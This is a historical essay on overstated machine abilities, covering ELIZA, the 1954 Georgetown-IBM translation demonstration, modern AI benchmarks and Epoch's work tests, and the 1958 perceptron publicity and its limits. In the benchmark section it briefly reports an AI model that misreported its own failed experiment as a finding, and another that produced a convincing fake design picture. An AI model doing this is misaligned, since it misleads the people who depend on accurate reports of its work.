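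The comparison helped engineers even more than it helped biologists. In 1943, as Natale and Ballatore recount in *Imagining the thinking machine*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of how nerve cells behave. The perceptron and today's neural networks descend from that line of work. In the second of his talks, MacKay described a more brain-like machine made of gates that would open only when a signal exceeded a randomly varying threshold. He seems to have thought this would require a new kind of hardware. Neural networks now do something similar as programs on digital chips, so Turing was closer to the truth about how it would happen.

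But a comparison that suggests good experiments can also lead to wild promises. In February 1948, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter described on the radio a mechanical pet, rather like a tortoise, that he was about to build. It would moan pitifully in cold weather, nestle against its owner's leg in the evening, prefer women to men and give intruders electric shocks. He challenged anyone to tell whether it was alive without watching it for a long time. The tortoises he built steered towards a light, turned away when they got close, and shuffled back and forth when they hit something. This was remarkable behaviour for such simple machines, but none of them nestled against its owner. Jefferson remarked that a real tortoise would find one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

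Turing and Young were right that comparing computers to brains was useful to researchers, who knew which parts of the comparison they were testing. Hartree was also right that it misled laymen. Few people outside research heard the careful versions. Turing gave his talk on the Third Programme, which by the BBC's estimate had 1% of the audience for its three national networks in 1949. Newspapers reached far more people, and they used the word "brain" without the careful comparison.

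### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. The program contained no information about any subject and followed a separate list of rules called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum explained in his 1966 paper that he chose this setting because a therapist can ask about something obvious without seeming ignorant, since the patient assumes that the question has a purpose.

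For each sentence that a user typed, the program went through the following steps:

- It searched for keywords listed in the script. Each keyword had a rank, and if there were several, the highest-ranking one usually won.
- It tried to match the sentence to a decomposition rule belonging to that keyword. The rule is a pattern that cuts the sentence into numbered pieces.
- It put some of the pieces into a reassembly rule, which is a template for the reply. Most patterns had several templates, and the program took them in turn so that it didn't repeat itself too soon.
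- If it found no keyword, it printed an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on", or returned to something that the user had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum's own example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The keyword is "you", and the pattern is any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The program uses this pattern to split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It then inserts the third piece into the template "What makes you think I [third piece] you" and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

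The program would have handled "owe" or "outrank" exactly as it handled "hate", though its reply looks like it came from somebody who is listening closely and is perhaps a little hurt. If the same rule is applied to "Thank you for listening to me", piece 3 is "for listening to", and the reply is "What makes you think I for listening to you". A good script has other rules to catch cases like this, and users supplied the rest of the meaning themselves.

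### What people made of it

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that it had been very hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human. He told the better-known stories ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In one, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, started typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room.

The two reactions differ because some users were mistaken about what they were talking to, while the secretary presumably was not. She knew ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy, so correcting the mistake would not have changed her reaction. We should treat these stories with caution because they are one man's recollections, written after he had turned against much of his own field, and nobody at the time counted how many users reacted in either way.

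Some psychiatrists went further than the users. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues described a similar program in 1966. They said it needed more work before clinical use, but suggested that a computer system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour where therapists were scarce. Weizenbaum was appalled that a psychiatrist could think such a program might do therapy at all.

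Weizenbaum concluded that even brief exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also came to think that people should argue about what computers ought to do rather than what they can do. He believed it was morally wrong to hand some jobs, including a therapist's, over to a machine, however well it performed, because those jobs require the kind of understanding that comes from living a human life.

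According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what they read in a conversation, not as a chatbot. The familiar story is that he set out to build the first one. If the paper is right, users who found meaning in ELIZA's replies were doing what he wanted to study, though he hadn't expected the effect to be so strong.

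Most people who later tried "ELIZA" used copies that other programmers had written in other languages, not Weizenbaum's own program. The original code was unavailable to the public for more than fifty years, until researchers found a printout among his papers at MIT. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Rupert Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes getting the program to run again on a simulated version of the original IBM computer. Anyone can now check how the program behaved, though not how its first users felt.

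### Human words for today's models

Writers still describe machines in human terms, and researchers can now measure how much. In *AnthroScore*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) took sentences about technical systems, blanked out the system's name, and had a language model estimate whether a word like "she" or a word like "it" fitted the gap better. Over 15 years, research papers described these systems in steadily more human terms, and papers about language models did so most. News headlines used more human terms than the papers they reported on.

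This matches the pattern of the 1940s, when scientists supplied human terms and headline writers added more. The score is limited because it measures wording, not whether anyone was misled. "Memory" is now a harmless technical word. A 1971 New Scientist headline that Natale and Ballatore found, "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling", was less harmless, because the "feeling" was a sense of touch.

Surveys of whether people think AI has experiences give very different numbers depending on how the question is worded. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two thirds thought it was at least possibly capable, and people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more capable. In a larger American survey from 2023, which Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues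 (2025) reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, one in five adults said that some AI system was already sentient. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, instead asked for the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median estimate was 5% among the American public and 1% among AI researchers.

These results are compatible. Somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot has experiences can say that it might have them and still answer "no" when asked whether it is sentient. But a headline announcing that two thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious would be false. The surveys also can't show cause and effect in the link with chatbot use. Talking to a chatbot may make people more inclined to see a mind in it, or people already inclined to see one may talk to it more.

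### Why ELIZA's lesson only half applies

People often cite ELIZA as proof that a machine can talk well without understanding anything. That was true of ELIZA, and a 2025 experiment suggests that conversation is still a poor way to judge a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. The judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of character. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21% of the time.

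The 73% is far above what Turing predicted for the year 2000, though Gonçalves would probably not count it, since he reads Turing as ruling out any machine that people had specially prepared for the test. The similar results for GPT-4o and ELIZA are more telling, because GPT-4o could write working software and ELIZA couldn't add 2 and 3 when running its therapist script. The judges were mostly responding to style, which is very weak evidence of either ability or its absence.

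A sceptic who was unimpressed by ELIZA's conversation could correctly dismiss the whole program, because it had no other abilities. The same sceptic would now be wrong, because models that chat fluently also solve hard mathematical problems and complete long software tasks. Those results can be verified without relying on anyone's impression of a conversation, by checking whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests.

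Explaining how the machine works doesn't help as much as it used to. Weizenbaum could print ELIZA's rules, and a reader who followed them knew what the program could do and why it would fail on "Thank you for listening to me". A frontier model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and even its builders can't tell what it can do by examining them. They have to give it tasks and check the results.

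## A prepared demonstration taken as general ability: the translation machine of 1954

A test shows what a machine can do in general only if its builders didn't prepare it for the particular tasks it contains. On January 7, 1954, reporters at IBM's headquarters in New York watched an "electronic brain" translate more than 60 Russian sentences into good English. They reported that it had a vocabulary of only 250 words, but hardly any reader could have known that the builders had picked those words, and given them code numbers, to suit the sentences in the demonstration.

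### Why Georgetown and IBM staged it

Léon Dostert, who ran the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University, came up with the idea for the demonstration. He had organised the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, though many people had expected it to fail. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert was a sceptic when he went to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, where most speakers speculated about future methods. He left convinced that machine translation could work, and that a small experiment on a real computer would achieve more than further theory. Until then, researchers had tried out their ideas only on paper and with punched cards.

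Dostert had been a friend of Thomas J. Watson, the founder of IBM, since the 1930s, and IBM had donated the interpreting equipment for the Nuremberg trials. The company now provided its new scientific computer, the 701, and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, handled the linguistic work. Dostert chose Russian because the US government worried about how little it knew of events in the Soviet Union.

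Both partners stood to gain from publicity. IBM was only beginning to develop computers for non-military uses. Dostert wanted money for research, which Hutchins thinks was probably his more important aim.

### How "ugl-" became "angle"

The dictionary had 250 entries. Some were whole Russian words, and others were stems or endings, which the program matched separately. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code selected one of six rules, and the other two were signals for rules that neighbouring entries called up. In simplified form, the rules worked as follows:

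- Rule 1 reversed two words. It turned "gyeneral mayor" into "major general".
- Rule 2 chose between two English equivalents according to a code on the next entry.
- Rule 3 dealt mainly with endings. Depending on a code on the previous entry, it either put a preposition such as "of" in front of the noun or printed nothing.
- Rule 4 chose between two equivalents according to a code on the previous entry.
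- Rule 5 chose according to a different code in the word that followed, for example between "quality" and "the quality".
- Rule 6 printed the first equivalent and left the order alone.

One of the journalists' favourite sentences explained how the size of an angle depends on the arc and the radius. The machine's translation began "Magnitude of angle is determined by". The second word of the Russian is "ugla", which the program split into "ugl-" and "-a". It then took these steps:

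- The stem "ugl-" had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle". Its first code, 121, called up rule 2, so the program checked the second code of the next entry. A 221 there meant the first equivalent, and a 222 meant the second.
- The next entry, "-a", had 222, so the program chose "angle".
- The ending "-a" had a first code of its own, 131, which called up rule 3. The program looked for 23 as the third code of the entry before it. It found 25 instead, so it took the equivalent "of" and put it in front, making "of angle".

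In a sentence about coal, the Russian word was "uglya". Rule 2 would have printed "coal" only if the ending "-ya" had the code 221.

Newsweek reported that Garvin had worked out "rules of context and syntax" for interpreting "ugl", which made the feat sound harder than it was. A Russian reader would not find "ugla" or "uglya" ambiguous, because they are forms of different words and are spelled differently. Garvin created the ambiguity by cutting both down to the same stem. If he had stored the whole words, the program would have translated both correctly without any rule.

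Hutchins found only two verbs in the set whose two translations reflected a real ambiguity in Russian. One was "yavlyayetsya", which the program could translate as "appears" or "constitutes". The program chose between them using a code that Garvin had put on the preceding word. "Vladimir" had the code for "appears", which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The word for "understanding" had the code for "constitutes", which gave "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions".

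This worked for the prepared sentences. But "yavlyayetsya" can also mean "is". If Garvin had added "director" to the dictionary and tried "Vladimir is the director", the code on "Vladimir" would still have produced "Vladimir appears". In another sentence, about the science of oxygen compounds, the program relied on the word "compounds", although the verb's subject was "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery" and supposes that Garvin would have agreed.

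### What it could not translate

The program had no information about which words were nouns, verbs or adjectives. It could check no more than a word or two in either direction, and it could swap only adjacent words. Russian uses case endings where English often uses prepositions, and Garvin gave each ending at most one preposition, the one he thought was most common. Russian has no word for "the", so he added it to the few dictionary entries that needed it.

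Michael Zarechnak, who later worked on translation at Georgetown, noted that the experiment avoided negatives, questions and sentences with more than one clause. Nearly all the verbs were in the third person. One exception was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The machine could translate "They prepare TNT", but Garvin had not equipped it for "They do not prepare TNT" or "Do they prepare TNT?"

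Such limits are reasonable in a first experiment. But the 60 sentences were close to a complete list of what Garvin had made the machine do, and an observer who took them as a sample of Russian would have wrongly concluded that it could handle a good deal of the language.

### What the reporters printed

Hutchins reconstructed 65 sentences, or 61 without minor variants. Most were about chemistry, and they repeated a few patterns. "TNT is prepared out of coal" has much the same structure as "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". Only twelve of the reconstructed sentences appeared in any report from the time.

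Journalists preferred the sentences on other subjects. Nearly all the newspapers quoted three that IBM had highlighted in its press release, about angles, speech and international understanding. So readers saw a few varied sentences from a large, repetitive set, and the most varied sentences depended most on codes made for the demonstration.

The press release contained more caveats than this selection suggests. Dostert called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and emphasised that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. IBM also said that even this small piece of two languages had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Very few reporters repeated that comparison, though it was the release's best warning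 that language would be difficult.

But the release also contained Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", translation by computer "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Harry Kenny of the Christian Science Monitor quoted both the caution about books and the forecast, but he also wrote in his own words that IBM and Georgetown expected a number of "brains" to be translating "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. His version extended the forecast from several languages to all and left out the restriction to important functional areas.

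Kenny also reported that the machine translated about two and a half lines a second. The 701's printer ran at the same speed, 150 lines a minute, so he had probably mistaken the printing speed for the translation speed. Newsweek noticed a nine-second wait before one translation and called the process disappointingly slow.

Robert Plumb of the New York Times gave the size of the vocabulary and added that there were no foreseeable limits to how many words the device could store. But the 701's magnetic drums had only 8,192 locations, and the "ugl-" entry took up ten of them. The drums therefore had room for about 800 entries of that size, and longer words needed more space. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd did say that the company would design a special machine for translation, but it did not exist yet.

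The boldest claim appeared in the New York Herald Tribune. Earl Ubell correctly explained that the ending decided between "angle" and "coal". He then predicted that the machine would eventually handle a Russian version of "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", and pick the right meanings of "taxied" and "apron". *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) lists this among Dostert's predictions, though Hutchins doubted whether the words were Dostert's. Hutchins later concluded that Ubell had probably made it up, because no other newspaper reported it.

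Translating Ubell's sentence requires much more than the "ugl-" rule could do. "Apron" is spelled the same whether it means the airport kind or the kitchen kind, so its ending can't show which is meant, and the word "housework" wrongly suggests the kitchen kind. Ubell did say "eventually", and today's language models translate the sentence easily, but he was wrong to treat the demonstration as the beginning of a method that would lead to such translations.

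*Georgetown-IBM experiment*, a dated list of contemporary coverage, gives twenty headlines from newspapers and magazines, including those of two editorials and a letter. None mentions how small the vocabulary was. The Los Angeles Times ran a cautious headline, "Electronic brain may be near as translator". The Globe and Mail in Toronto used the forecast as its headline, "Electronic translations possible in five years".

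### Macdonald's sober account

Neil Macdonald wrote the best early report, in the February issue of the trade magazine Computers and Automation. He printed all six rules, a diagram of how the program looked up a word, and a table showing how the "angle" sentence passed through the codes. A patient reader could have worked out from the table how little information about Russian the machine needed.

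Macdonald was enthusiastic, and expected scientists to read foreign technical literature as it came off the presses. But he described 250 words and six structures as simply a Kitty Hawk flight, and insisted that "a vast amount of work" remained before machines could translate more languages, or more of any one language.

Some press coverage was critical too. Within a week, the Christian Science Monitor pointed out in an editorial that a language has several hundred thousand words, and questioned whether the machine's translations would be stiff. Science News Letter reported that the method would have no practical value until a device could read a printed page, because someone had to punch every sentence onto a card.

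These cautions all treated the problem as one of size or convenience. If the machine's only flaw had been its small vocabulary, the obvious remedy would have been to add words. Dostert encouraged this view by telling journalists that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times as many words as in the demonstration, but only about 17 times as many rules. He was assuming that rules written for the old words would also work for most new ones. The demonstration could not test this, because Garvin had selected its sentences to suit the rules.

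### Was it a deception?

Some of Georgetown's rivals thought that the computer had retrieved whole sentences from its memory and that Dostert had passed them off as translations. Hutchins considers this true of the sentences on general subjects and partly true of the chemistry ones. But his step-by-step account suggests that "whole" is too strong, since the program assembled the "angle" sentence from thirteen dictionary entries and used the same procedure for every other sentence.

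His distinction between the two groups is still right. The chemistry sentences followed patterns that would have worked with new words. Somebody who added the Russian for another substance could probably have got a correct translation of the form "They prepare X out of Y". This was a real ability, but it covered only a small part of what chemists write. The general sentences depended on codes that Garvin had chosen to make those particular sentences come out well, and adding more such codes could not have extended the system to ordinary Russian.

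There is also some evidence that Garvin was trying to build more than a trick. His dictionary gave the verb in "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" two equivalents, "we transmit" and "transmit", with a code to keep the program from printing "we" twice. No sentence in the set needed "we transmit", so Garvin would have had no reason to include it if he only wanted to fool an audience.

A demonstration in 1961 came much closer to fraud. Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left the Georgetown project to start a company, showed a conference at Teddington in England excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, but her group refused every request to try another Russian text. Hutchins calls this a clear deception. The organisers in 1954 were open about the small vocabulary and did not claim to have a finished product. But as far as the published accounts show, no reporter got to supply a sentence.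 The audience would have learned more from one ordinary sentence outside the prepared list than from another fifty on it.

The 1954 demonstration accurately showed what the machine had done, but it was misleading about how far the result extended. Dostert made this worse a year later when he wrote that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had shown that people did not need to edit the text before or after. Those claims held only for sentences that he and Garvin had chosen.

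### The money and the resentment

If the demonstration was meant to attract funds, it succeeded. The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a good friend of Dostert's, paid for research at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation. It gave about $400,000 over the first three years, and nearly $1.5 million later. Dostert soon had more than twenty researchers.

The Georgetown researchers spent a few months examining the 1954 coding and then abandoned it. This is the strongest evidence against how people had interpreted the demonstration, and it also undermines the comparison with Kitty Hawk. The Wright brothers improved the same basic aeroplane for years after their first flight, while Georgetown had to start again with different methods. By January 1957, four groups there were working on competing methods.

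Researchers elsewhere also disliked learning about scientific work from newspapers, and they thought it wrong to exhibit a system that wasn't even a prototype. Many had not known that Dostert was working on translation. None of them was nearly ready to demonstrate a system of their own, so some were probably jealous, but their objections were sound.

Hutchins credits the publicity with stimulating new projects at MIT, the University of Washington, Cambridge, Milan and several other places. A Soviet computing official, Dimitrij Panov, apparently saw the translation system at IBM in 1954, and by 1956 his institute had built a small one. Its dictionary held 952 English words and recorded whether each was a noun, a verb or an adjective, which made the system much easier to extend.

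Jacob Ornstein warned in the journal Science in 1955 that the enthusiastic publicity had made the problem look largely solved, but almost no one else told the general public this. Hutchins also blames government departments for believing the optimistic predictions and funding projects without asking enough questions. The three to five years Dostert had predicted ended between 1957 and 1959. Georgetown's later systems, which had to translate real Russian texts, produced rougher English than the 1954 machine, and the official ALPAC report used this comparison against them in 1966.

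### From a benchmark score to useful work

People now judge AI models largely by benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing them. As in 1954, people are tempted to generalize from the result. A model that scores high on professional questions may seem ready to do a professional's job, and companies encourage this idea. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

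Epoch AI, a research group that runs several benchmarks, has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In the first round, announced in October in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the percentage that the model's work meets. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The models had to find the relevant background and use the necessary tools, as an employee would.

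The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The next round, published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six recent models had met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

A score of 65% does not mean the model saves 65% of the work. Hong and her colleagues point out that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, and that somebody still has to find and correct every mistake. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A manager who read only the finished report might well have believed that finding.

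Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In the November tests, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. But Fable 5.1 designed a chart too crowded to communicate much, even after being given many examples of Epoch's style. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. Hong reported that they also preferred their own output to better work by people.

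This last weakness is a good reason for Epoch to have people do the marking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D design job in which GPT-5.5 produced a convincing but fake picture. To catch it, a judge had to open the project file and inspect the shapes, which an AI that can't reliably operate design software won't do. The disadvantage is sometimes smaller. OpenAI found that its automatic grader for another set of professional tasks agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

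Benchmark scores were a poor guide to the differences between the leading models on Epoch's tasks. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 was behind, but the two did equally well on Epoch's own tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index by November 11. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled that score but finished far behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. With so few tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance, and another employer's tasks might rank the models differently.

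### Is a benchmark a prepared demonstration?

A fixed public benchmark resembles the 1954 demonstration in two ways. Its tasks are narrower than the job they seem to represent, because the designers need answers they can easily mark. Developers can also know in advance what it will test, and preparing a model for the test raises its score more than its ability. Hong and colleagues compare some models to a high-school student whose teachers prepare him for one particular exam.

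But the 1954 demonstration differed from today's AI benchmarks more than it resembled them. Dostert and Garvin chose both the sentences and the dictionary, and they showed the press a series of successes. A benchmark scores many competing models on the same tasks and counts their failures. Its designers often have no connection with the companies whose models they test. Training on similar questions may inflate a model's score, but nobody normally writes an entry for each question, as Garvin did for each word.

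The 1954 machine and today's models differ most clearly in how they handle new tasks. The 1954 machine could not translate a Russian sentence whose words were not in its dictionary. Epoch's staff gave frontier models work that was not designed to suit them, and the best models met most of the requirements. The models were less useful than their benchmark scores had suggested, but much of the ability the benchmarks measured carried over to the new work.

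Models can already do some of Epoch's work, even though "none met the standard on any task" in the October test. The test originally included making a basic chart, but Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task and partly automated it in the office. This selection was the opposite of that in Dostert's demonstration, where the audience saw only tasks that the machine could do.

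## Forecasts reported as results: the perceptron and the ten-year predictions

Newspapers reported Dostert's translation forecast as a forecast and said how many years it covered. But when the US Navy announced the perceptron in July 1958, reporters mixed up what a program had done that day, what its inventor thought possible in principle, and what the Navy supposedly expected. Eleven years later, the perceptron's critics made a guess that was similarly mistaken for a result, and many people came to believe that neural networks could not work.

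### What the computer did in July 1958

Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, and the Office of Naval Research had supported his project since July 1957. In *perceptron*, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) describe the press demonstration he gave on July 7 at the US Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland. (They put it in 1959, but the newspaper stories they quote are from July 1958.) Rosenblatt had no perceptron to show, so he used a program that imitated one on the bureau's IBM 704, a two-million-dollar general-purpose computer.

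The input was a stack of punched cards, each representing a picture with a square in its left or right half. The Christian Science Monitor reported that after about 100 squares the program could sort left from right with 97% consistency over 100 trials, and that it had picked up the difference after only 30 or 40 squares.

This result was real, because the program had reached its answers by adjusting the strengths of its own connections, but it was very narrow. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, explains that the perceptron compared pictures by how many lit points they shared, not by shape. Squares on the left often share points with one another but never with a square on the right. If Rosenblatt had scattered squares and triangles of about the same size over the whole field, the program couldn't have told them apart. It also couldn't recognise that a square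 on the left and a square on the right were the same shape.

### Who dropped "in principle"

Rosenblatt (1958) set out his own hopes that summer in his laboratory's magazine. He began by announcing the imminent birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He was more careful about its uses. He wrote that the perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, but that a machine that translated speech was one stage beyond what then seemed attainable. Near the end he warned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, and that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future".

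On July 8, the New York Times ran a United Press International dispatch about the demonstration. It began with the Navy revealing "the embryo of an electronic computer" that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The article also included Rosenblatt's own claim that it would be possible in principle to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious.

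| Ability | Rosenblatt's version | Newspaper version | What went missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and self-reproduction | Possible in principle, in brains that somebody might build | The Navy expects this computer to have both (New York Times, July 8) | "In principle" |
| Translating speech | A possibility, one stage beyond what seems attainable | Later perceptrons will do it instantly (New York Times, July 8) | The doubt about whether it would work |
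| Sorting what it sees without training | Proved on paper for a modified design, with a working model due within a year | The first system held to be capable of it (Christian Science Monitor) | That nobody had built it |

The largest change was in the opening sentence, which presented consciousness as expected rather than possible in principle. Something is possible in principle if no known law rules it out, which is a much weaker claim. The wire service had both versions and put the stronger one first. It attributed the expectation to the Navy, and somebody there may have said it, but probably not Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's funding of the project and took part in the event. In December, Rosenblatt told The New Yorker that Yovits disapproved of "all the loose talk" about mechanical brains and preferred the term "self-organizing system". Rosenblatt was less careful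 with the word "brain" and added that a self-organizing system was precisely what any brain was.

Within a week, the Times partly supplied the missing qualification about translation. On July 13 it reported that the perceptron needed only one more step of development to translate speech, but that Rosenblatt had called the step difficult. Smithsonian magazine quotes the article's headline as "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

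The Monitor's phrase about needing no human training probably came from Rosenblatt's laboratory, since it matches his magazine article almost word for word. Dobson and Mosteirin treat it as the reporter's mistake. Rosenblatt's article described two designs. The simpler one needed an experimenter to force the right answers during training. Left alone, it ended up giving the same answer to everything. Rosenblatt had recently proved that it would form its own categories if the stored strengths faded over time, and he was starting to test this on the 704. He presented a theorem about an unbuilt machine as if the machine were about to arrive, so the reporter did not have to exaggerate much.

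In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), Rosenblatt blamed the popular press, which he said had fallen on the announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint about that headline was fair, but in 1959 he had himself written that the world now had a machine "capable of having original ideas".

Nobody involved had much reason to insist on the qualifications. Yovits told Olazaran that the Navy welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs public support for what it funds. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, the Navy spent $40,000 on the perceptron in 1958 and planned to spend $100,000 the next year.

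Rosenblatt's qualifier "in principle" is still easy to omit. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his remark about conscious brains without it.

### The learning rule

A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units detect light. Each association unit receives signals from a few sensory units, through fixed connections that Rosenblatt usually wired at random, and switches on if the total signal is strong enough. The association units send signals to a response unit through connections whose strengths, called weights, can change. The perceptron learns only by changing these weights.

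The response unit multiplies each incoming signal v by its weight w and adds up the results. Its output o is 1 if the sum reaches a threshold θ, and 0 if it doesn't:

o = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ≥ θ, otherwise o = 0

In 1960 Rosenblatt published the rule for changing the weights that became standard. A teacher supplies the correct answer t for each picture, and each weight changes by

Δw = η (t − o) v

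where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. If the answer was right, t − o is zero and nothing changes. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the weights of all the active connections go up. If it was 1 and should have been 0, they go down. Inactive connections have v = 0, so they stay as they are.

Suppose a perceptron has two association units, one that switches on for a square on the left and one for a square on the right. We want it to output 1 for left and 0 for right. The threshold is fixed at 0.5, and the learning rate η is 0.5. The weights start at 0.2 for the left unit and 0.6 for the right unit, so the perceptron initially gives the wrong output for both squares.

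| Card | Sum | Output | Correct answer | Left weight afterwards | Right weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Left | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

After two corrections, it gets both cards right. The room-sized Mark I perceptron had 512 association units, and a new square on the left would activate many of the same units as earlier squares on the left. This overlap is why a perceptron could give the right answer for positions it had never seen, and also why it had such trouble with shapes.

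Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every picture, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at MIT who became Rosenblatt's main critic, later said he hadn't believed this at first. When it turned out to be correct, he began to worry about the problems such a machine could not solve because no such weights exist.

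### Why one layer can't learn "exclusive or"

The simplest such case has two inputs. "Exclusive or" means that the output should be 1 if exactly one input is on, and 0 if both or neither are. For a response unit connected directly to the two inputs, that makes four requirements:

- With neither input on, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ must be greater than 0.
- With only the first on, the output must be 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
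- With only the second on, the output must be 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- With both on, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the second and third requirements gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth requirement. No weights satisfy all four requirements, so training cannot find any.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The output switches on when one input is active, because the sum is 1, but stays off when both are active, because the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

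Researchers knew this in the early 1960s, but they lacked a good way to train the extra unit. The learning rule needs a correct answer for every unit whose weights it changes, and a teacher knows the correct answer only for the output, not for a unit in the middle. Rosenblatt's 1961 report has a section on "back-propagating error correction", which uses errors at the output to change earlier connections. He had no efficient and reliable version of it, and he listed training these earlier connections among the problems still to solve.

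### Minsky and Papert's theorems, and their guess

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the Bronx High School of Science together, and people in the field remembered their conference arguments as "great spectator sport". One scientist called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream". They were also competing for money. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers wanted funds for bigger machines when they "didn't seem to be going anywhere". His co-author, the mathematician Seymour Papert, later admitted to "some hostility" behind their research.

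Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. A complete perceptron can overcome the two-input problem if one of its fixed association units happens to respond to both inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore asked the harder question of whether a perceptron can detect simple properties of a whole picture if each association unit receives input from only a small part of it.

They proved that a perceptron can't tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one association unit sees every point. With two points, this problem is the same as exclusive or. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points a unit must see grows with the size of the picture, reaching many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100. An ordinary computer can solve both problems with a short program.

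The theorems are correct, but David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, disputed how much they mattered. He replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too, and that nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This was a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it did little to show that the machine could be useful. Block also pointed out that Rosenblatt's group had always regarded the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as the finished design.

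Bernard Widrow, who had developed a similar learning rule at Stanford in 1960, thought the book was good mathematics about machines much simpler than the ones he was using. That was fair, but Widrow couldn't train his more complicated networks properly either.

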